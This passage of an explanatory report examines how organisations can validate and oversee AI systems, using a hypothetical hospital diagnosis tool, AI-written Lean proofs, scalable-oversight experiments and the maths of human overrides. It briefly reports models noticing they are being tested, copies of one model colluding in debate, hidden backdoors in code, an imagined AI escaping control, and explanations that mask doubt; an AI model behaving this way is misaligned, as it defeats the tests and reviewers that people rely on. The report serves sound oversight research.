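So 300 clean cases show only that the rate is probably below 1%. At a hospital with 12,000 patients a year, that still allows for up to 120 such errors. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, the hospital would need two and a half years of clean results. If the graders notice only half of the errors, every bound in the table doubles.

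Rare illnesses make this worse, because a hospital can measure how often DocBot misses an illness only on patients who have it. If one patient in 100 has a dangerous heart condition, a test on 300 patients would include about three who have it. Even if DocBot diagnosed all three correctly, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 63%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut fails for such small numbers.) The hospital can add past cases of the condition to the test to measure how often DocBot misses it, but those cases don't measure how often DocBot raises false alarms among ordinary patients.

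The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and an AI system's errors often aren't. Litwin and Parente (2026), in *Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Compared to Human Readers*, gave an older model the same 20 diagnostic cases repeatedly. The model was right every time on nine cases and wrong every time on ten. A hospital therefore learns very little by running a case again, and a hundred patients whose records share the same quirk may provide little more evidence than one.

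Statisticians have a rough correction for cases that come in groups. If each clinic supplies *m* cases, and *r* is the correlation between errors in two cases from the same clinic, then *n* cases are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 300 cases from ten clinics are worth only about 77 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. No correction helps with faults that have had no chance to appear. If the hospital buys a new scanner next year, this year's clean cases provide no evidence about how the system will perform with it.

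### Randomised and staged rollout

Shadow operation cannot show what happens once doctors see DocBot's diagnoses. They might catch its errors, or drop a correct diagnosis of their own because DocBot disagreed. To measure the combined effect, the hospital has to let some doctors use the system and compare their patients with those of doctors who don't. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening made this kind of comparison by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI.

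In a hospital, the same doctor would treat patients from both groups and might apply what DocBot suggested for one patient to the next. The hospital can avoid this by randomising whole wards or teams, but patients on one ward resemble each other, so the trial needs more patients. The hospital should choose the outcomes before the trial starts, such as deaths, unnecessary tests, and missed illnesses that bring a patient back within 30 days. It might also decide then what result would stop the trial early.

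A staged rollout is easier to accept if managers have already decided to adopt the system. One ward starts each month, in random order, until every ward has it. Wards still waiting act as a comparison. Without them, a winter flu season that made diagnosis harder everywhere could be mistaken for a problem with DocBot. Starting with a few wards also limits the damage if DocBot has a serious fault. A single hospital still has too few patients to measure very rare harms, so hospitals using the same version need to pool their reports.

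### After an update

A vendor may replace the model inside DocBot several times a year. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new model could have fixed two errors in every 100 cases, or fixed seven and introduced five. The five new errors would be in cases where doctors had learned to trust DocBot.

A vendor could also change a system's behaviour considerably without changing the model. MAI-DxO's instructions, for example, cut the cost of diagnosis by about a third with the same underlying model. In *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) propose deciding in advance which changes require a new validation, and requiring more evidence for systems that act more independently or could do more harm to patients. Experts they interviewed wanted several kinds of evidence, including comparisons with past cases, human review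 and continued monitoring, instead of one benchmark.

For DocBot, the hospital could keep a private set of its own cases, including every serious error found so far, and compare the old and new versions case by case. The new version could then run in shadow while the old one stays in use. This requires a contract that obliges the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available. For rare harms, the hospital should restart its count of clean cases unless it has good reason to think the new version fails on the same kinds of cases as the old one. Repeating a year-long randomised trial for every update would be impractical, because the vendor would probably replace the model before the trial ended.

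Tests of newer models have a further weakness. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a new model usually considered the possibility that it was being tested. If a system behaves more carefully when it detects a test, good results may not predict how it will behave at work. Shadow operation reduces this problem for a system like DocBot, since the records are real and arrive in the usual way. It helps less with an agent that can order drugs or change records, because the hospital has to block those actions during the trial and the agent may detect the block.

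## Deciding whether people can check the outputs

Shadow operation is useful only if someone can later find out whether DocBot or the doctor was right. A phone call can settle this for some outputs, but others can never be checked. Before the hospital decides who should review DocBot's work, it should identify, for each kind of output, what evidence would show an error, how soon that evidence would be available, and how much effort it would take to get.

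People may be able to check some of a system's outputs but not others. If DocBot diagnoses appendicitis and a surgeon operates, a pathologist can examine the appendix within days. If DocBot recommends a drug to prevent a stroke 20 years from now, no such test exists. Whether people can check an output also depends little on their own skill at the task, because they can check some outputs that they could never have produced.

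### When events give the answer

People can check a hurricane forecast within days by comparing it with where the storm went. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the center ranks it among its best tools. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storms' strength about as well.

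People can measure the accuracy of storm forecasts without understanding the model. A forecaster measures the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions, then averages it over many forecasts. The forecast doesn't change the storm's path, so forecasters can score every rival forecast, including those nobody acted on. Medicine is different because a diagnosis affects the treatment, which affects what happens to the patient.

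But the score comes too late to help with the current forecast. An official who must decide tonight whether to evacuate a town can't wait five days to see if the model was right. The forecaster can vouch for the model's record and confirm that tonight's forecast starts with the storm in the right place. Those checks don't settle whether a 20% chance of a direct hit justifies an evacuation, which depends on how much harm and expense an unnecessary evacuation would cause.

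A season's record also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Suppose a season has 15 storms, with 20 forecasts for each, and the errors in any two forecasts of the same storm have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for clustered data, those 300 forecasts provide only about as much information as 29 independent ones. A lead over one season is good evidence about ordinary storms but weak evidence about the rare storm that turns sharply just before landfall.

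### When checking is easier than producing

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. A two-by-two grid of numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below them, has a determinant, *ad* − *bc*, and a permanent, *ad* + *bc*. The determinant and permanent of a larger square grid also differ only in some minus signs. A shortcut lets computers find large determinants quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the width of the grid, *n*.

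In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) on the number of steps, for some positive constant *k*. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Each bound eventually exceeds every polynomial as *n* grows, since a polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals only exp(5 log *n*).

Anthropic's paper on VP ≠ VNP is 70 pages long. It came with about 73,000 lines of code in 324 files, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. The code is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. No mathematician had yet checked the whole proof by hand when 张 (2026) reported on it that week in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, but a hand check wasn't needed to find out whether the proof was valid.

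#### What Lean establishes

An author writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, then a proof in very small steps. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. An author can mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add an extra axiom, so a reviewer also has to confirm that the proof relies on neither.

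Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally demand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's results from October 2026. OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Lean's kernel has had a bug of the kind that could let a false proof through, but such bugs are a much smaller worry than tired referees missing errors.

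Length matters less when a computer checks a proof than when a person reads it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI proof of the hypothesis came with 17.4 million lines of Lean. But somebody still has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check went ahead only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

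#### What people must still confirm

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena gives an example in two lines of code. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless author might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

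That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the announced one is more dangerous, since its proof will pass. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

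A formal statement of VP ≠ VNP can also be subtly wrong. In Valiant's kind of calculation, a program can compute a number once and use it many times. If the formal definition allowed each result to be used only once, the theorem would be about a weaker kind of calculation and would be easier to prove. Nothing suggests that either company made this mistake, but only someone who reads the definition can rule it out. The number system matters too. Anthropic's paper is titled *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, while Aaronson describes the bounds as applying in every number system except those where plus and minus are the same. In those, the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. The two descriptions can both be right, because VNP contains polynomials besides the permanent, but they describe different theorems.

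Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. In an AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. That is still a lot to read, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups.

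Mathematicians can sometimes reuse earlier checks of a theorem's formal statement. Anthropic's *formalizing fermats last theorem* describes how a program confirmed that the theorem Claude proved matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts maintain. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) argued for writing formal statements of many open problems in advance, but warned that the statements themselves could be wrong. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean proofs, also warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

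A proof may be valid and prove the right statement without anyone understanding why the statement is true, so a mathematician could certify the theorem but be unable to explain it to a student. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, describes OpenAI's paper as impossible to read without AI help.

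Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draw up a rota for 200 nurses under 50 rules about rest, skills and holidays. Finding a good rota is hard, but a simple program can check one against all 50 rules in a second. The ward manager's job is then to notice any rule that nobody wrote down, such as that a newly qualified nurse should never be alone at night.

### When checking takes experts

In November 2026 a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. The proof assistant Lean had already checked the steps of the proof. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the hard question that remained was "whether the theorem proved is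 the one announced."

Stating that a mathematical construction is Yang–Mills theory requires a definition that physicists and mathematicians can agree on, whereas two lines of code are enough to state Fermat's Last Theorem. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing OpenAI's definitions with the standard ones. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as its test was slightly too weak, because a construction could pass without being Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction also passed. A less expert committee might have accepted the original test and reached the same verdict by luck.

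The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which no proof checker tests for. The committee had kept OpenAI's material private during the review, which drew some criticism. On November 25 it released the rest, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about. It also said it could not promise to review every other proof that people sent in.

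Few organisations could get five such people to examine one output, let alone a thousand outputs a month, so expert checks suit a small number of important outputs or a random sample of ordinary ones. Experts may also have to redo much of the work. Three computer scientists, Khanna, Putterman and Song, recently published a faster method for a classic network problem. The main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson quotes the three describing their remaining task as verifying the work carefully and then simplifying it.

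In medicine, hiring experts may not produce a firm answer. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma requires, among other things, that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow. Gitau notes that trained pathologists disagree about borderline cells often enough to change some diagnoses. If three pathologists vote and the majority decides, the record shows a definite answer but not how close the vote was. A high score against such records shows only agreement with the experts, as with the consensus scoring keys in the Boston study.

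### When the answer comes late, or for only one option

Some outcomes take too long to be useful for review. Suppose DocBot recommends one of two blood-pressure drugs for a 50-year-old patient. It may take decades to learn whether the patient has a stroke, and by then the vendor will have replaced DocBot many times. Even then, the doctor will know only how the patient did on the drug they took. A randomised trial can show which drug works better on average, but DocBot may have picked the other one because of something particular about this patient, and the trial can't show whether that choice was right. The hospital could track blood pressure, which responds within weeks, but it would then be checking whether DocBot is good at lowering blood pressure and hoping that this prevents strokes.

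Hiring has the same gap. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and 100 of them would do well. An AI system picks 50, of whom 40 do well, and the firm is pleased with a success rate of 80%. It never learns about the 60 good applicants among the 950 it rejected. If the system marks down anyone who took time off to raise children, nothing in the records of the 50 people hired will show it.

The firm could test the system by hiring some rejected applicants at random, but only about 6% of them would do well, so this would be expensive. It would do better to choose at random among applicants close to the cut-off, where a mistake does little harm. That would show whether the system's ranking predicts performance near the cut-off, but not whether it wrongly ranks some people at the bottom.

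Strategic advice is even harder to check. If an AI system advises a hospital to merge with its neighbour, the hospital can't try both options, and many other things will change in the same years, so the outcome won't clearly show whether the advice was right. A reviewer can check the patient numbers, identify the assumptions the advice depends on, and test whether the advice changes when those assumptions do. These checks can expose bad advice, but they can't show that merging is the better choice, so a reviewer who signs a form stating that it is claims more than the evidence supports.

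### Methods that extend what people can judge

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Much of the research treats the weaker judge and the stronger system as fixed and looks for a procedure that gives the judge an advantage.

One approach is to split a task into parts small enough for the judge to check. DocBot might support a diagnosis of a blood clot in the lung with three claims: the patient took a long flight last week, has a fast pulse, and had a raised result on a particular blood test. A nurse could confirm each claim from the record. The method assumes that the judge can check every part, and that the whole is right if the parts are. Lean guarantees the second condition for proofs because it also checks how the parts fit together. Nothing does this for a diagnosis, so all three claims could be true even if DocBot has left out a fall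 that explains the symptoms better.

An AI critic is a second system that looks for faults in the output and reports them to the judge. The judge no longer has to find the errors, but must be able to tell real faults from invented ones. If the critic objects to every diagnosis, a judge who can't tell them apart is no better off than before.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, a judge who knows little about the subject may still reach the right answer. The method assumes that true arguments persuade the judge more often than equally polished false ones. It also assumes that the debaters really are opponents, but two copies of one model might have little reason to expose each other's false claims.

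### Two experiments with people

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple versions of these methods on non-experts answering questions about medicine, two areas of law, and the invented language Lojban. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, then discussed each question with a language model that had answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a single-round debate.

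People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by copying its answers. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and people still answered 72 of those 192 correctly. But since they finished four points behind the model overall, they must also have answered incorrectly in roughly 100 cases where it was right.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer. In 20, the model had switched to supporting it. In 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model said, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions works only if wrong answers come with inconsistencies that a layperson can spot, and the researchers expect it to fail against a model that is wrong but consistent. This is more of a problem now, because the experiment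 used GPT-3.5, which was already old.

Reading both sides first raised the final score from 69% to 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, and those are the cases that matter for oversight. The researchers had not planned the analysis behind this second finding in advance, so it is a good reason to run another experiment but not to change hospital practice.

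The second experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 paid British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions GPT-4 suggested looking into. This is a modest form of both splitting and criticism, and it assumes that the judge can find good evidence and will weigh it fairly.

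The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 75%. Ten other people who did the research with no AI help scored 73%. Two of those ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, though this may mean little with so few people.

The most worrying result is that after 20 minutes of research, people had become more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people found support for some claim in the argument and let it raise their confidence in the conclusion. If so, a reviewer who checks a false diagnosis line by line and confirms the true parts may become more confident in it than a reviewer who doesn't check it at all.

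Bowman and colleagues had reported more hopeful results in 2022, when people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who talked with the model for longer did worse. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model, which helps only while people know things that the model doesn't. Doctors know far more medicine than the freelancers did, so they might do better than the people in these experiments. But the two 2025 results are a reason not to assume that a reviewer with a search engine and half an hour can check an answer.

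### An experiment with weaker and stronger models

Using people as judges is slow, so in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used weaker language models instead. They set up four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to find the liar among them. In Debate, the Guard judges between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, it looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Wargames, it tries to stop an imaginary AI from escaping its company.

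The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the Guard has a rating of *G* and Houdini has *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of games. But these ratings are specific to the game, and a model with less general ability than its opponent can still have the higher rating as a Guard if the game favours the overseer. The researchers therefore measured how skill at each role rises with general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard.

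They also considered oversight in steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each would give 0.9⁵, or 59%. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
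| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debates barely helped the judge. Debate has by far the highest score, but a judge could score 50% by tossing a coin, while a random player would almost never win the other games.

These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of many matches, and the fit for Backdoor Code may be too pessimistic. In the actual matches, even the best attackers won little more than half the time against the worst Guards. The more capable attackers won more often because more of their programs worked, not because they were better at hiding a backdoor.

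More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in Debate, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. A hospital needs a test in which the questions get harder and the judge stays the same.

The approach assumes that the weaker judge is honest, is capable enough to take part, and gets steadily better at overseeing as it becomes more capable. In the stepwise version, each model that passes inspection must also be trustworthy enough to inspect the next. The researchers asked the models to act as adversaries, which may be a poor imitation of a system that misleads people for its own reasons.

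### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

DocBot can write an explanation for any diagnosis. How much a convincing explanation should reassure a doctor depends on how often DocBot writes equally convincing ones for wrong diagnoses. Suppose DocBot is right 75% of the time, and writes a convincing explanation for 95% of its right diagnoses and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, doctors should raise their estimate of the chance that DocBot is right from 75% to 76%.

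In the first experiment, the model argued for either answer on request, which shows how easily it can produce such paragraphs. An explanation is also another output of the same model, and it may not describe the calculation that led to the answer. It may also hide doubt. Gitau imagines a program that rates a cell as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else, then reports only "plasma cell". The explanation for that verdict could be as fluent as one for a verdict the program rated 99% likely.

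Explanations are still useful as lists of things to check. If DocBot's reason is that the patient's potassium level is dangerously high, a nurse can check the laboratory report, but there is nothing specific to look up if the reason is that "the overall picture suggests" a disease. The hospital could ask the vendor for explanations that give checkable facts, with a link to each source. Even then, a reviewer can confirm a true claim and become more confident in a false answer, as the freelancers did.

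### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second AI system can read every output without getting tired, but it will miss errors caused by facts that neither system has. If DocBot makes ten errors in 100 cases and the checker independently catches 90% of them, one error remains. But if five of the ten come from facts missing from the record, such as an allergy that nobody entered, the checker will miss all five because it reads the same record. It catches 4.5 of the other five on average, so 5.5 errors remain.

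Two systems can also share errors because they learned from the same textbooks and websites, or because the same company trained them. In the second experiment, GPT-4 wrote the research questions for checking its own answers, and experts judged only about 40% of those questions likely to help. Models from different companies may still be similar. Aaronson's first impression was that the Anthropic and OpenAI proofs of VP ≠ VNP used similar techniques. The similarity may reflect the problem more than the models, but a hospital shouldn't treat two vendors' systems as independent opinions until it has compared their mistakes.

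Finding errors may also be a separate skill from doing the work. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even for problems they could solve. Lean avoids most of these problems because it is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, not anything learned from the model's training data.

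### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also try to examine a model's internal computation as well as what it writes. A language model computes a very large set of numbers between receiving a question and answering it, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. If a reviewer could tell from them that DocBot was guessing, or that an agent was hiding something, a polished explanation would matter less.

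On December 3, Lindsey (2026) set out Anthropic's view in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on such tools. The interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and is now concentrating on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

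A translation of this kind can give a reviewer reason to look harder at a case. If it reads "unsure about the dose", a pharmacist should check the dose. If it contains nothing alarming, the pharmacist learns less, because the tool may have missed a problem. A translation can also be readable but wrong, so these tools need testing on cases where researchers already know what the model was doing.

### What a reviewer can certify

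If a hospital asks reviewers to sign that an output is "correct", many will sign without having confirmed that it is. The form could instead ask them to confirm only what the available check can show.

| Type of task | Available check | What a reviewer can honestly certify |
|---|---|---|
| Events soon give the answer, as with hurricane paths | Score past forecasts against what happened | The system's record is this good, and today's input data look right |
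| Checking is much easier than producing, as with Lean proofs or a nurses' rota | Run the checking program, then read the formal statement or list of rules | The result meets the stated conditions, and they say what we meant |
| Checking needs expert work, as with the Yang–Mills proof or a disputed diagnosis | Pay independent experts to examine the most important outputs and a random sample of the rest | These experts accept this output, or accepted this share of the sample, and disagreed on these points |
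| The answer comes years later, as with long-term treatment | Compare with trial evidence, watch early signs, follow patients up | The facts are right and the advice fits the evidence so far |
| The answer comes only for the option chosen, as with hiring | Choose at random among close calls and compare results | The people we hired did this well; we know little about those we rejected |
| The answer never comes, as with a one-off strategy | Check the facts, vary the assumptions, consider alternatives | I found no factual error, and the advice depends on these assumptions |
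| The reviewer can judge only with AI help | Test the helper first on cases with known answers | I found no fault, using a method that catches this share of known errors |

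## Calculating when a human override helps and when it does harm

A doctor who reviews DocBot's diagnoses will correct some errors but also replace some correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. When the system is usually right, the reviewer has far more chances to do harm than to help.

### The override formula

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *r* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Corrections raise accuracy by *e* × *r*, and wrong overrides lower it by (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review therefore changes accuracy by

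*e* × *r* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose DocBot diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 10% of them wrong. The reviewing doctor corrects 25% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct diagnoses. The doctor therefore fixes 25 of the 100 errors but introduces 45 new ones among the 900 correct diagnoses, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Accuracy falls even though the doctor leaves 95% of the correct diagnoses alone, because DocBot makes nine times as many correct diagnoses as errors.

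Review leaves overall accuracy unchanged when *f* equals *e* × *r* / (1 − *e*), which is 2.8% in this example. If DocBot's error rate falls to 1% and the doctor still corrects a quarter of its errors, that threshold drops to about 0.25%. Review would then do harm if the doctor spoiled more than about one correct diagnosis in 400.

| DocBot's error rate | Break-even *f* if the doctor corrects 25% of errors | Break-even *f* if the doctor corrects 50% |
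|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.51% |

The same condition has a simpler form. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that when the AI is the more accurate party, and the reviewer changes its answer only when the two disagree, the pair beats both of them alone exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong. In the example, 25 of the 70 overrides were right, or 36%. A hospital can apply this test without knowing DocBot's error rate, because it only has to find out who was right in the cases where a doctor overrode DocBot. (An override that replaces one wrong diagnosis with another changes nothing, so it counts on neither side.)

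In the earlier comparison of DocBot with a doctor on 100 patients, only the doctor was right in four cases and only DocBot was right in 14. A doctor who always insisted on their own judgement would therefore lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot, the doctor would have to be more than three and a half times as likely to insist when right as when wrong.

### Seven medical studies

Campagner and colleagues also collected data from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. Some of the AI systems were real and others were simulated. Their counts are detailed enough to work out *r* and *f*:

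| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | *r* | *f* | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17.3% | 66% |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16.3% | 78% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20.0% | 77% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 39% | 9.9% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11.2% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10.4% | 84% |
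| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 80% |

In the four studies where the AI beat the unaided doctors, the doctors' final decisions with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone. In the other three, their final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors or the AI alone. Correcting many of the AI's errors was not enough to ensure a more accurate result. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for doctors examining growths in the bowel, but they also changed almost four times as large a share of its correct answers to wrong ones.

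Campagner and colleagues call the first pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. But by their own counts, radiologists in the knee study kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times after seeing the AI's correct one, and gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. The other three studies where the AI was ahead show the same imbalance, so these doctors lost accuracy mainly by keeping their own wrong diagnoses. Telling them to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made things worse. However, they had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and a doctor who sees DocBot's diagnosis first may give in more easily.

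### When some errors cost more than others

The formula so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that each correction saves *B* on average, each wrong override costs *C*, and reviewing a case costs *k*. Review is then worth having if

*e* × *r* × *B* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C* > *k*.

Among the same 1,000 patients, doctors correct 25 of the AI's errors and wrongly override it 45 times, and review costs $30 per case. If each wrong override costs $1,000, the overrides cost $45,000 and the doctors' time costs $30,000. The 25 corrections must therefore save at least $75,000, or an average of $3,000 each. Review would be worthwhile, even though it lowers accuracy to 88%, if the errors it corrects cost more than three times as much as the ones it introduces. This could be true if the doctors mostly catch missed heart attacks, and mostly err by sending healthy patients for an extra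 test.

If the doctor wrongly overrode only 1% of correct diagnoses, review would raise accuracy to 91.6%. But if each error cost $1,000, the improvement would save $16,000 per 1,000 patients, about half the cost of the review. And if DocBot were wrong only 1% of the time, even a doctor who never overrode a correct diagnosis would make only two or three corrections per 1,000 patients, at about $12,000 each.

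Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* that in radiology and bail decisions, keeping people in the process may be worthwhile even when an AI is more accurate and cheaper, if people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. This argument works only where someone has shown that the reviewers catch those errors. Reviewers can also introduce such errors, as when a doctor changes a correct diagnosis of a heart attack to indigestion. Because DocBot is usually right, the doctor has many opportunities to do this.

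### What experiments have found since 2020

In the best-known review of this question, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They compared the results using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

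On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (*g* = −0.54), but outperformed both when the people were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46).

One set of experiments in the review used the same design for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, which is better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their review can't confirm this, but it would explain why a human reviewer is least useful where the AI is furthest ahead.

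Combinations also did much better than people alone (+0.64). If a hospital compared only doctors using DocBot and doctors working without it, it would probably conclude that the arrangement was a success, and might never notice that DocBot did better alone. This may explain some of the more favorable findings in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI, usually on short-term measures of a single task. These benefits are real, but a study must also test the AI by itself to show whether the doctor's involvement helps.

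The 2024 review has clear limits. Most of the systems it covered were older than today's language models, and the results varied widely between experiments. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

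Newer systems have not reversed the main finding. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together again did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so individual figures may be wrong. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in so many other ways that the division of labour may not be the cause.

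#### Do the experiments give people a fair chance?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the 74 papers behind it and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance of finding out when the AI was likely to be wrong.

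When people got feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

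The objection is reasonable, and a hospital could try an improvement based on it, but only where doctors find out the right answer soon enough to learn from it.

### Four more right answers in 952

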